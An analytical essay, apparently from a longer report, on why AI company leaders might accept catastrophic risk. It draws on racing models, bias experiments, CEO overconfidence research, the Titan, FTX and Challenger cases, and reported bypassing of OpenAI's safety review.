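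This model multiplies a leader's belief that AI could cause catastrophe by his messianic belief that he is more careful than his rival. A leader who holds only one of these beliefs has no extra reason to hurry. One who holds both strongly has more reason to hurry than a leader who only wants the money. More evidence that AI is dangerous would make the leader who holds both beliefs hurry even more, unless it also lowered his opinion of his own safety work.

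### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan proposes two ways to make racing less attractive. One is to penalize only the company that deploys an unsafe AI, so that the loss no longer cancels out. He calculates that the penalty must be 2D, because each of the two players would lose D in the disaster. Nobody could collect the penalty if the world ended, so he suggests that companies deposit the money before deployment and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. He accepts that no company could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, but argues that smaller sums would still help, especially against disasters that people would survive.

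The figure of 2D doesn't quite fit this proposal, because Tan's equation charges the company only if its AI turns out to be unsafe, whereas the company would lose the deposit whenever it deployed without a certificate. A guaranteed loss can be smaller and deter just as well. If the AI has an 80% chance of being safe and a disaster would cost 1,000, a guaranteed loss of 400 has the same effect as a 20% chance of losing 2,000. No company could post even the smaller deposit if the disaster is extinction, but the difference could matter for lesser disasters.

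Tan's other remedy is to share the prize through a windfall clause, an agreement to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. The second player's share must be at least:

S* = (1 − π) × D / (I + 2 × (1 − π) × D)

In the same example, this comes to about 49%. The second-place company would have to receive almost as much as the winner, which few investors would accept in advance. If both received exactly half, neither would gain anything by being first.

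These remedies work less well on a leader who believes he is saving the world. Sharing profits does not reduce the saviour premium, because he is worried about his rival's AI, not his rival's income. Liability deters him less because he expects his own AI to be safe. If he puts his own risk at 10% and his rival's at 30%, he expects a penalty of 2D to cost him 0.2 × D, which equals his premium. The full penalty would therefore only put him in the same position as an ordinary competitor who faced no penalty.

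### Recklessness without distorted beliefs

Competition can make AI companies reckless even without utopian or apocalyptic beliefs. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the market is large enough, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three racing labs that get through the takeoff, the period when AI advances fastest, in 18 months. A common cap on the share of resources they put into research would lengthen it to 69 months.

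Gan attributes the difference partly to competition for commercial leadership and partly to each lab bearing only some of the danger it creates. By his estimate, competition accounts for 44% of the extra risk of catastrophe if the risk at full speed is 25%, and for 65% if that risk is 75%. In his model, one lab's restraint does not slow the race, because the other labs still gain as much from speeding up. These figures come from illustrative assumptions, not measurements of real labs, but none of the results requires leaders to misjudge the risk or believe they are special.

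A reckless decision therefore doesn't prove that a leader's beliefs are distorted, since a leader with accurate beliefs might have made it under the same competitive pressure. We could learn more from how he reacts if a competitor adopts precautions as good as his own. If he was racing for the rewards of winning, he has as much reason to hurry as before. If he was racing because he thought the competitor was dangerous, he should now be more willing to wait. If he instead finds a new reason why only his company can be trusted, motivated reasoning becomes a more plausible explanation.

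## Experiments on biased judgement

The formal models take a leader's estimate of the risk as given. Experiments can test whether wanting a particular answer changes the estimate, because an experimenter can randomly give some people a reason to want that answer and compare their estimates with those of otherwise similar people.

Kunda argues that what people want to be true biases their search for evidence without their noticing. If she is right, two people who read the same file but want opposite conclusions should reach different ones, and each should think their own is fair.

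### One case file, two predictions

In the 1990s the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues tested this with a mock lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000 after a collision. One subject played the plaintiff and another the defendant. Both read the same 27 pages about the case, knew that the other had the same pages, and guessed what a real judge had awarded. They then had 30 minutes to settle. Every five minutes without a deal cost each of them $5,000 in legal fees, and if they never agreed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

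In the early experiments, plaintiffs' guesses were on average almost twice as high as defendants'. The subjects earned a bonus for an accurate guess, so they were not simply bluffing. But the stakes were small. In the version that Autor (2006) describes in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, the bonus was one dollar, and $10,000 in the lawsuit was also worth one dollar.

Pairs who disagreed most about the judge's award were also the least likely to settle. But a stubborn person might both make extreme guesses and refuse reasonable offers, so this didn't prove that bias prevented settlements. In 1995 the researchers therefore varied when people learned their role. Some learned it before reading the file, and others only after reading it and writing down their guesses. Pairs who learned their roles late disagreed less about the award and settled more often. The researchers' explanation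 was that it is easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate once you have made it.

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated this experiment in a computer laboratory. Learning one's role early again made settlement less likely, but the effect was much smaller than in the original, and their Bayesian analysis shifted most of the credibility to a model with no effect. They still call the replication successful, partly because biased weighing of the legal arguments accounted for the whole effect on settlement. That seems generous, and the original experiment probably overstated how much it helps to learn one's role late.

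A chief executive is always in the position of the participants who learned their role before reading the material. By the time testers hand him a safety report, he has spent years raising money and hiring people on the promise that the model will work. An outside reviewer who read the same report before learning which company had built the model would be closer to the participants who learned their role afterward. The experiments suggest that the executive and the reviewer would disagree, and that the executive would not feel biased.

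These experiments show less clearly how a biased prediction becomes a bad decision. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, ran the lawsuit experiment with 98 business students, whose results counted towards their grades. On average, predictions differed by $6,562 in pairs that settled and by $41,800 in the ten pairs that did not. But going to the judge cost each side about $25,000 in fees. At the start, a plaintiff who expected $60,000 should have accepted anything above $35,000, and a defendant who expected to pay $20,000 should have offered up to $45,000. Even a $40,000 gap left room for a deal, so something else must have helped prevent these pairs from settling. One possible cause is each person's sense of a fair settlement, which the researchers found was also biased towards their own side.

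### Advocates with nothing to gain

In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) found a similar bias in people who had no money at stake. In his classes at two leading American law schools, 391 students held mock Supreme Court hearings about insider trading. He assigned them, at random or by surname, to argue for the government, argue for the defendant or act as the judge. Afterwards, he asked them in an anonymous survey who would really win. More than half of the government's advocates predicted that the government would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of the defendant's advocates. The student judges fell in between.

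Most of these students had known their role for 40 minutes or less. Those who had known it for five days were, if anything, slightly less biased, although they had also read more about the case.

Researchers can detect this kind of bias without knowing the right answer. The same evidence can't support two different probabilities, so if advocates for the two sides disagree on average, at least one side must be wrong. Researchers could in principle use the same method on estimates of extinction risk, which nobody can check either, but people aren't randomly assigned to AI companies. Industry respondents in Field's survey seemed calmer than safety researchers, but the survey can't show whether working in industry made them calmer or whether they were already calmer when they joined.

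Spamann doubts that "motivated reasoning" is the right name for what he found. He cites Engel and Glockner (2014), who point out in *Role Induced Bias in Court* that the bias persists after people give up the role, and with it any reason to favour one side. A rival explanation is that people faced with mixed evidence build a coherent story from it and then believe the story. Kunda could reply that advocates want to be right, since her definition covers any wish about the outcome. Spamann says the mechanism matters little in practice, because the prediction is wrong either way.

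The result makes utopian or messianic beliefs less necessary for explaining why an AI leader might overrate his company's safety. A chief executive argues the company's case to investors, regulators and recruits every week, and doing so could bias him even if he owned no shares and held no such beliefs. Those beliefs might make the bias worse, but none of these experiments tested that.

### From students to executives

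Research on practising lawyers gives little support to the idea that executives would be more careful than students because they have more experience and far more at stake. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked 481 American attorneys with a case set for trial to name the minimum result they were aiming for and estimate their chance of achieving it. When the cases ended, the researchers compared the estimates with the results and found that the lawyers had been overconfident.

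*Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) describes a 2008 study of Californian civil trials, in which 61% of plaintiffs and 24% of defendants had rejected a settlement offer better than the result they got at trial. The mistake cost plaintiffs $43,100 on average and defendants $1.14 million. Lawyers with more years of experience did no better.

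These figures somewhat exaggerate the bias. A party who rejects a good offer and loses may have been unlucky, and cases tend to reach trial because somebody was too optimistic to settle. Lawyers also partly choose their clients, as Spamann notes, so some may take a case because they already think it is strong. But AI leaders choose their side too, and founders are unusually likely to have thought from the start that their company was a good idea. The job may then bias them further.

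One experiment suggests that experience can make people more biased. In *Forming beliefs about adjudicated outcomes* (1995), only subjects in roles they knew well from their own work were too optimistic about the result. This is hard to reconcile with the student experiments, where novices were biased too.

Experienced negotiators also seem to choose comparisons that favor their own side. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review a field study of pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, where the two sides disagreed about which other districts were comparable. Autor points out that the two sides may have answered strategically and that the study was not an experiment. Still, an AI company that says it is more careful than its competitors can also choose which competitors to mention.

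Higher stakes don't necessarily reduce bias, because they give a person more reason to be accurate but also more reason to want a particular answer. In an experiment by Engel and Glockner, a reward of 100 euros for correctly predicting a court's ruling did not reduce the bias of people playing prosecutor or defence counsel. That sum would be trivial to a billionaire, but AI company leaders' lack of feedback may be a more important difference. Trial lawyers tend to be overconfident even though they find out within a few years whether they were right, and nobody has yet seen how superintelligence turns out.

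The power executives hold may also make them overconfident. Nathanael Fast and colleagues reported five studies of power and overconfidence in *Power and Overconfident Decision-Making* (2012). In some, people recalled a time when they had power over someone else, and in another the researchers assigned them to a powerful or powerless role. Feeling powerful made people more overconfident, and they lost money as a result. The effect disappeared when the researchers made powerful people feel incompetent. Remembering a time of having power is very different from running a company, so the experiments are better evidence that power increases overconfidence than of how much it does so in executives.

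The evidence is weaker for moral licensing, the idea that people who feel virtuous allow themselves to behave worse afterwards. It might explain why a leader who believes he is saving the world cuts corners. In a 2015 meta-analysis of 91 studies, Irene Blanken and colleagues found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations, which is fairly small. Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott reanalysed the evidence in 2019, corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and concluded that the true effect was probably much smaller and might be close to zero. Moral licensing is therefore a poor basis for accusing any particular leader. It also differs from benevolent preemption, in which the leader thinks the risky act is itself virtuous.

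### When a prediction fails

Some AI leaders put dates on their forecasts, which makes it relevant how believers react when a predicted date passes. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologist Leon Festinger and two colleagues, is the famous study of this question. They sent observers into a small group near Chicago whose leader, Dorothy Martin, predicted a great flood for December 1954 and promised that flying saucers would rescue the faithful. The book reports that when neither came, the believers became more committed and started looking for converts. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. He argued that the belief would be easier to keep if other people came to share it.

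Thomas Kelly challenged this account in 2025, using newly opened archives. He found that the group had sought converts well before the flood was due, and that afterwards Martin recanted and the group soon fell apart. He also found that the researchers had interfered in the events they described, for example by faking psychic messages.

If Kelly is right, the group best known for hardening its beliefs after a failed prophecy did not do so. Other evidence supports dissonance theory, and some people surely do cling to failed predictions. But critics who compare AI companies to doomsday cults can't assume that a missed date will make the companies' leaders more fervent. They would have to look at what each leader does. Amodei's guess that powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026 offers one opportunity, although he said only "might", so a later arrival would not prove him wrong.

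### What reduces the bias

Telling people about the bias does very little. Subjects whom Babcock and Loewenstein warned about it expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think that they themselves were immune. Spamann reminded half of the students in two of his classes that they were no longer advocates and should answer as neutral observers, and he detected no effect. A chief executive who has read this research may therefore be no less biased, and may only be better at spotting bias in his rivals.

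Making people consider the weaknesses in their own case works better, at least with students. In the 1997 experiment, Babcock and colleagues asked half of the pairs to list those weaknesses before they negotiated. The average gap between the two sides' predictions was $21,783 without the list and $4,676 with it. Nine of the 26 pairs without the list failed to settle, compared with one of the 23 pairs with it.

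The experiment was small, so the true reduction in the gap could plausibly be anywhere from about $3,000 to $31,000. The instructions also told plaintiffs that judges often award less than they expect, and told defendants that judges often award more. Some students may have adjusted their guesses just because of these statements.

Stark and Milyavsky tried the same method on 468 students from twelve American law schools. Listing weaknesses made the students' predictions less biased, even among those with a strong need for clear answers, who were more biased to begin with. It did not correct their views about what settlement would be fair. An AI company leader likewise has to judge both how likely a model is to cause harm and whether it is fair to expose the public to that risk. A similar exercise might improve the first judgement but not the second.

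Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues could not reproduce the method's benefit with practising lawyers in real cases, where it would be most useful. They suggested that a deeper investment in the outcome "may increase resistance to de-biasing interventions". Founders are probably more invested in their companies than lawyers are in a single case.

Another approach is to make people justify their judgements to somebody else. In experiments that Kunda reviews, people who expected to do this relied less on first impressions and considered more alternatives. In one study they also predicted other people's answers to a personality test more accurately, and were less overconfident. But it helped only if they knew before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their judgements. For a safety decision, this means telling the leader, before the test results arrive, who will question him. If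 he is told afterwards, he may only work harder to defend his judgement.

Having to justify a judgement can even make it worse. In one experiment, it led people to give more weight to irrelevant information, apparently because they were thinking harder about all the information they had. A larger problem is that the people in these studies had no reason to prefer one conclusion, so the results show that accountability can correct hasty thinking, but not that it can overcome a strong wish to reach a particular conclusion. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded in a 1999 review that accountability works best when people don't know the views of those they must answer to, since otherwise they tend to adopt those views. A chief executive who reports to directors he chose himself usually knows what they think.

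Before carrying out a plan, a team can also hold what the psychologist Gary Klein calls a premortem, in which members suppose that the plan has already failed and write down why. This lets a nervous employee describe a problem without seeming disloyal. The technique draws on a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell and colleagues, who found that people explain an event more fully when they assume it has definitely happened. However, a longer list of reasons is useful only if it changes the decision, and a leader can read about twenty ways his model might cause a disaster and still find a plausible objection to each.

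## Studies of chief executives and inquiries in other industries

Most subjects in the experiments on bias were students rather than executives. Finance and management researchers study the chief executives of large companies, but they can't randomly assign executives to be overconfident, and few executives would take a personality test for a stranger or answer it honestly. The researchers therefore infer executives' traits from their actions.

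### Inferring traits from behaviour

The best-known method uses stock options. An option lets an executive buy company shares at a fixed price. If that price is $10 and the shares now trade at $14, he can make $4 a share by using the option and selling. He has good reason to do so as soon as the rules allow, because his salary and reputation already depend on the company. If he holds valuable options for years, he presumably expects the price to keep rising. *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (Malmendier and Tate, 2004) applied this idea to the heads of Forbes 500 companies, classing them as overconfident if they persistently failed to reduce their exposure to their own firm.

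They predicted that an overconfident executive would dislike raising money from investors, because he would think they undervalued his company. He would therefore invest too much when the company had plenty of its own cash and too little when it needed outside money. As predicted, overconfident executives' investment followed cash flow more closely than other executives' did, particularly at firms that depended on selling shares.

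An executive might also hold options because of inside information. Bayat, in *Does CEOs' holding of vested options measure overconfidence?*, followed executives from firm to firm, found that company and market conditions considerably influenced when they exercised their options, and rejected the measure. The economist Steven Kaplan and colleagues defend it in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, which uses detailed assessments of executives' personalities. Executives who held their options too long had many of the characteristics of overconfident people. But one of those characteristics was lower general ability, and investment by less able executives also followed cash flow more closely. Some of the apparent effect of overconfidence may therefore come from lower ability.

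*It's all about me*, a 2007 paper by Arijit Chatterjee and Donald Hambrick, measured narcissism in 111 chief executives who ran computer hardware and software firms between 1992 and 2004. It used four signs: how prominent the executive's photograph was in the annual report, how often press releases named him, how often he said "I" or "my" in interviews, and how much more he earned than the firm's next best-paid executive. Executives with higher scores changed strategy more boldly and made more and larger acquisitions, and their firms had more extreme and less steady results.

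These are crude signs of narcissism. A public relations department may choose the photograph, and a board may overpay a founder because investors would panic if he left. Amodei's essays are full of "I" because he wrote them in his own name. Cragun, Olsen and Wright, in *Making CEO Narcissism Research Great*, count five methods of measuring narcissism in chief executives, so two researchers can easily mean different things by the word.

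Mathew Hayward and Hambrick had earlier studied hubris, or exaggerated self-confidence, by looking at takeovers. A buyer usually pays more than the target's market price, and paying a lot more makes sense only if the buyer can run the business much better than investors expect. In 106 large acquisitions, buyers paid higher premiums when their own company had done well recently, when the press had praised their chief executive, and when he scored high on a measure of self-importance. Recent success may simply have given buyers more to spend, but that would not explain why press praise also went with higher premiums. On average, the buyers' shareholders lost money after the deal.

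### Does boldness pay?

Overconfidence also has benefits. *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?* (Hirshleifer, Teoh and Low, 2012) found that between 1993 and 2003 companies with overconfident chief executives took on riskier projects and invested more in innovation. For the same research spending, they also obtained more patents and more citations to those patents than other companies. An earlier version of the paper reported that this advantage appeared only in innovative industries, and that overconfidence was not associated with lower sales, return on assets or market value relative to assets. Another study, of 627 chief executives at 290 large firms between 1980 and 1994, found that when an overconfident one arrived, the firm's patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, rose by 25 to 35%.

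These results are correlations, and the cause may run the other way. A board that has already decided to bet on a new technology may look for a bold person to run the company.

Researchers have since pooled many such studies in meta-analyses. Miao, Coombs and colleagues (2025), in *CEO overconfidence and firm performance*, found that firms with overconfident leaders performed better on average, especially in countries with assertive and individualistic cultures. Burkhard, Sirén and colleagues predicted that this link is stronger where executives have more freedom to act, and the 199 studies they drew on in *Nothing Ventured, Nothing Gained* generally supported the prediction. Founders of AI companies usually have a lot of this freedom.

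The findings on narcissism are less consistent. Chatterjee and Hambrick, quoted in the American Management Association's *The Chief Egotistical Officer*, found no systematic effect on average performance. Kraft (2022), in *The Double-Edged Sword of CEO Narcissism*, proposes that narcissists may help a company by making it more innovative. In another meta-analysis, of 124 studies, the link between narcissism and performance depended strongly on how narcissism was measured. It was often weak or even negative when executives described themselves, and small but positive when other people rated them. The psychologist Pavlína Honsová, who co-wrote a meta-analysis of this research, considers signs of narcissism such as the size of an executive's signature unreliable, according to the Prague University of Economics and Business' *Is a narcissistic boss an asset or a liability for a company*.

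Even a clear benefit to performance would be poor evidence about safety, because performance here means results for the company and its shareholders. Investors can spread their money across many companies. If an investor has equal stakes in twenty firms, and bold executives ruin five and triple the value of another five while the other ten keep their value, the investor ends up 25% richer. People outside a company who might die in an accident can't protect themselves this way.

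Schumacher, Keck and Tang, in *Biased interpretation of performance feedback* (2020), concluded that overconfident chief executives react less than others to both good and bad news about their company's performance. If the same is true of safety tests, an overconfident leader would underreact to both alarming and reassuring results, whereas a leader engaged in motivated reasoning would question only the alarming ones. To tell the two apart, we would need to know how the leader responded to good results, which people seldom ask about after an accident.

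### Recalls, injuries and strong boards

There is much less research on harm to customers and workers, and two of the more relevant studies are about pay and the pressure to meet forecasts rather than personality. Adam Wowak and colleagues reported in 2015 that companies that paid their chief executives more in stock options were more likely to recall unsafe products, though the link was weaker when the chief executive was a founder. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel found in 2017 that injury rates were 5 to 15% higher when a firm met or just beat analysts' profit forecasts than when it missed them or beat them easily. Managers may have cut safety spending or hurried their workers to meet the forecasts.

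There is better evidence that boards can restrain an overconfident leader, although most of it comes from studies of takeovers. In Hayward and Hambrick's sample, hubris raised the premium more when the chief executive also chaired the board and when many directors were company insiders. Finance researchers later found that overconfident executives made fewer acquisitions when their boards were dominated by outsiders and not too large. The effect was stronger for purchases of unrelated businesses, which overconfident executives are especially prone to make.

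A leader can also influence the people who are supposed to restrain him. *How narcissistic CEOs steer boardroom conversations toward risk-taking* (Dolan, 2024) describes research in which narcissistic chief executives, particularly those who chaired the board, steered its discussions towards taking risks. And a forceful leader may choose weak directors. In that case the board's weakness is partly a result of his personality, and changing its formal powers might achieve less than the takeover studies suggest.

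### The Titan submersible

OceanGate, an American company, took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic, 3,840 metres down, in a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull. On 18 June 2023 the hull imploded and killed all five people aboard, including Stockton Rush, OceanGate's co-founder and chief executive. The Coast Guard investigated for two years, and the head of its inquiry called the deaths "preventable", Michigan Public (2025) reported. Investigators thought Rush would probably have faced criminal charges if he had survived.

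Aerossurance's *OceanGate Titan* reproduces the part of the Coast Guard's report about how Rush ran OceanGate. In January 2018 David Lochridge, the director of marine operations, inspected the first hull and raised safety concerns. At a meeting afterwards, Rush said he had hired Lochridge for his careful approach to safety, but that Lochridge's idea of the correct way was "fundamentally opposite of the approach that I want to take". He also said he would not force anyone to join his "religion". OceanGate fired Lochridge soon afterwards.

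OceanGate later scrapped that hull and built another. It tested the new one in only 11 dives, none deeper than 170 metres, before taking passengers to the Titanic, and added the old hull's 49 dives to the new one's record. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang as the submersible came up from a dive. When a contractor passed on this and other worries, an OceanGate director told her that she didn't have "an explorer mindset", and the company sent her home early. The National Transportation Safety Board's separate inquiry, *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), blames an inadequate engineering process and a flawed reading of data from the hull's sensors.

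Rush staked his life on the hull, so he presumably thought it safe enough. His death shows that personal danger makes a leader careful only if he believes the danger is real. This weakens the argument, sometimes made about AI, that company leaders would never run a serious risk of extinction, since they would die too.

He also deceived people. Carrier Management (2025) reports that he obtained his credentials with a fraudulent letter about his service at sea. When a Coast Guard reservist on OceanGate's staff warned him in 2017 that the planned dives would be illegal, he replied, according to the reservist, that he would "buy a congressman". He may have lied about safety while believing that his vessel was safe, since someone who is sure that the experts are wrong may see no harm in misleading them.

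OceanGate's shortage of money is the obvious rival explanation. Some passengers had paid years in advance, and by 2023 the company was asking employees to go without salaries for a while. The Coast Guard found that OceanGate put "financial expediency" before safety, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Some of Rush's shortcuts also seem to have come more from impatience than from vision. He had the front dome fastened with four bolts instead of 18 because it took less time, and in 2021 the bolts sheared and the dome fell off while a ship was hoisting the submersible aboard.

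Still, the case comes unusually close to the comparison we want, in which a different person makes the same decision at the same company. Lochridge knew the vessel and the company and reached the opposite conclusion from Rush. The comparison is imperfect because Lochridge didn't have to raise the money. But Rush had sidelined his board and was in effect chief executive, safety officer and main pilot, so his opinion was usually decisive.

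Rush was confident in his own engineering judgement. He thought regulators were less technically skilled than he was and that vessel certifiers hindered innovation, but he didn't claim to be saving humanity. His case is therefore evidence of what can happen when a leader overrates his competence, and much weaker evidence about utopian or apocalyptic beliefs.

### Bankman-Fried's gambles

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, claimed to be acting for the good of the world and said he meant to give away most of his fortune. He belonged to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. In a podcast in March 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen offered him an imaginary bet with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying the one we have. Bankman-Fried accepted, with some caveats. Cowen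 objected that anyone who kept taking the bet would almost certainly end up with nothing, and Bankman-Fried answered that they might end up with something enormously valuable.

On average, each round leaves 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 Earths for every one staked. After ten rounds of double or nothing, the average is 1.02^10, or about 1.22 Earths, but the chance that anything is left is 0.51^10, or about 1 in 840. Someone who cares only about the average should keep playing forever. The earlier calculation of how much risk a leader should accept also considers only the average.

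FTX collapsed eight months after the podcast because Bankman-Fried had let his trading firm, Alameda Research, spend billions of dollars of FTX customers' money. In November 2023 a jury convicted him of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, testified that he said he would flip a coin that would destroy the world if he lost, as long as winning would make the world more than twice as good. She also said he didn't think rules against lying and stealing were compatible with his aim of doing the most good.

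Ellison had pleaded guilty and was hoping for a lighter sentence, so she had a reason to blame Bankman-Fried's ideas. The podcast supports her account of the gambling, since he gave much the same answer there before anyone accused him of a crime. His sincerity is harder to judge. In messages to a Vox journalist days after the collapse, he agreed that much of his talk about ethics, though not all, had been a front.

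The jury had to decide whether Bankman-Fried committed fraud, not why. His stated philosophy makes the fraud easier to understand, because if he expected to do far more good with customers' money than they would, and was willing to risk losing everything, he had few reasons not to take it. But Bernard Madoff ran an even larger fraud without any such philosophy, and desperate traders often use other people's money to cover their losses. At the sentencing, Judge Lewis Kaplan said that Bankman-Fried regretted "a very bad bet about the likelihood of getting caught", which could also be said of many ordinary criminals.

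Few people at FTX could have stopped Sam Bankman-Fried. John Ray, who took over the company in bankruptcy, reported that many of its subsidiaries had never held a board meeting. As with OceanGate, we can't separate the effect of Bankman-Fried's beliefs from that of his nearly unlimited power.

### NASA's 1 in 100,000

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. If the managers' figure was right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only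 one.

The engineers also disagreed with one another. For the main engines alone, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre estimated a 1 in 300 chance of failure, while engineers at the manufacturer estimated 1 in 10,000. NASA's managers again said 1 in 100,000. The safety officer who had studied the solid-fuel rockets counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights. Feynman thought that mature designs and careful inspection might get the failure rate just below 1 in 100.

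The shuttle's record fits a risk of 1 in 100 per flight far better than 1 in 100,000. NASA flew 135 missions and lost two orbiters, Challenger and Columbia. The chance of losing at least two would have been about 39% at the higher risk and roughly one in a million at the lower.

The O-rings, rubber seals in the solid rockets, had eroded on earlier flights, which the designers had never intended. Because the erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, officials said they had a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that if a new bridge's normal load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor. Managers grew more confident about the next flight each time one returned safely, although nobody understood why the erosion varied.

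NASA also loosened its standards for the engines. Originally, sample parts had to run for twice as long as the part NASA wanted to certify. When cracks appeared in the turbine blades, NASA set the limit at the running time when inspectors had first seen a crack, although the crack could have formed earlier. Later, officials proposed to count only a completely broken blade as a failure. Feynman thought that NASA made such changes to keep to its schedules, because engineers couldn't work fast enough to meet the original standards.

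He gave two possible explanations for the managers' low figure. They may have wanted to reassure the government so that it would keep funding them, or they may have sincerely believed the figure, which would mean they hardly communicated with their own engineers. He didn't choose between the two, and the crew faced the same danger either way. An ordinary public agency, with a budget to defend and launches to carry out, underestimated the risk a thousandfold without needing a leader with a sense of mission.

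Feynman found one part of the shuttle programme where this gradual self-deception had not taken hold. A separate group tested the flight software as a suspicious customer would, and treated any error as serious. Its late-stage tests had found only about six errors in the programme's history. Managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests because they seemed unnecessary, and Feynman urged them not to.

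### What carries over to AI companies

All three inquiries followed a disaster, which biases the lessons we can draw from them. Suppose that 80 of 100 founders ignore their engineers' warnings and 20 listen, and that 5% of each group have a disaster (these numbers are invented). Four of the five resulting inquiries would find a stubborn founder who ignored warnings, even though ignoring them didn't make disaster more likely. We could discover this only by also studying the founders whose products didn't fail. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, failed in its first three attempts to reach orbit before succeeding on the fourth in 2008. If the fourth had also failed, people might now cite his persistence as an example of hubris.

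Writers on business failure often make the mistake of judging chief executives in hindsight. *The Origin of Failure* (2017) notes that people have "anecdotally attributed" the collapses of Enron, WorldCom and several other companies to hubris. Once a company has collapsed, people can easily find arrogance in its chief executive, though they might have praised the same behaviour as vision a year earlier.

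Hindsight is less of a problem when someone wrote down the warning before the accident. Lochridge finished his inspection more than five years before the Titan imploded, and NASA's engineers had the record of earlier rocket failures before Challenger flew. For AI companies, a dated objection from inside the company is therefore better evidence than an account given after an accident, if we also count the objections that turned out to be wrong.

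Some findings about executives should apply quite well to AI companies. Chatterjee and Hambrick studied technology firms, and the industry seems to attract the traits they measured. Charles O'Reilly, who studied narcissism at technology companies, told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2014) that Silicon Valley rewards grandiosity and "we almost select for these people". The meta-analysis *Narcissism and Leadership* found that narcissists were more likely to become leaders but were no more effective as leaders. But if most heads of AI companies are unusually sure of themselves, the trait can't explain why one delays a release and another doesn't.

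The stock-option measure applies less well to founders, who may keep their shares to stay in control even if they don't expect the price to rise. Malmendier and Tate also predict that overconfident executives will be reluctant to use outside investors' money, but AI companies have raised enormous sums from them.

Feynman found that NASA's managers put the risk at 1 in 100,000, far lower than its engineers did. AI companies don't all follow this pattern. Amodei's estimate is 25% and Hubinger's is "above 10%", though the two figures measure different things. A leader who admits to a large risk can still let standards slip as NASA did, by treating each release that caused no disaster as evidence that the next will be safe. Outsiders can detect this by comparing how a company defined a failed test before running it with how it defined failure after seeing the result.

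## Decisions in which a safeguard was weakened or bypassed

Leaders of AI companies have sometimes set a safety rule, or called for one, and later acted against it. Outsiders can compare the rule with what the leader did and the reason he gave. Well-documented cases include two from OpenAI, one from Anthropic and one involving Musk.

### Altman and the safety board

OpenAI's internal deployment safety board reviews new models before release. On 6 May 2026, jurors in *Musk v. Altman* watched a recorded deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief. She said Altman had told her that the company's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the board. A lawyer asked her whether Altman was telling the truth when he said this (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*), and she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under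 Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

The journalist Keach Hagey had described the same incident a year earlier, while promoting her biography of Altman. She said the model was GPT-4 Turbo and that OpenAI's top lawyer told Murati he had said no such thing. Hagey's account seems to rest partly on messages Murati had saved, so it is not fully independent, but it shows that Murati's story predates the trial.

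Murati gave her account under penalty of perjury, although she now runs Thinking Machines Lab, a competitor of OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that OpenAI responded to the lawsuit as a whole by saying Musk brought it to undermine a competitor of xAI. That motive, if real, has no bearing on whether Murati's account is accurate.

Even if Murati's testimony is accurate, it doesn't establish that the model did not go through the review. Altman may have misunderstood his lawyers, though Murati plainly didn't think so. She also testified that by autumn 2023 Altman was "not always" candid with her.

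Altman gave a legal reason. Nothing in Murati's account suggests that he mentioned curing diseases or beating a reckless competitor, and there are simpler explanations. One is that he was in a hurry. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023, told TIME in 2025 that AI teams had repeatedly been "forced to cut corners and skip steps" to launch before a competitor, though she didn't name a company. Another is that he wanted to avoid an argument. Murati and Sutskever had both complained about his conflict-averse management, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, and a manager like that might well tell a worried colleague that the lawyers had already settled the matter.

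A leader who thought that every week of delay caused deaths would also have wanted to avoid the review. We can only guess whether Altman thought this.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligence within four years. Sutskever would make it his main work, and the company would give it 20% of its computing power, as Shapira described in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*. OpenAI justified the team by citing the danger of superintelligence. In the announcement, Sutskever and his co-author, Jan Leike, warned of human extinction. They also admitted, in a passage quoted in TweakTown's *OpenAI disbands team dedicated to mitigating existential risk of AI*, that nobody knew how to control a superintelligent AI or stop it from "going rogue".

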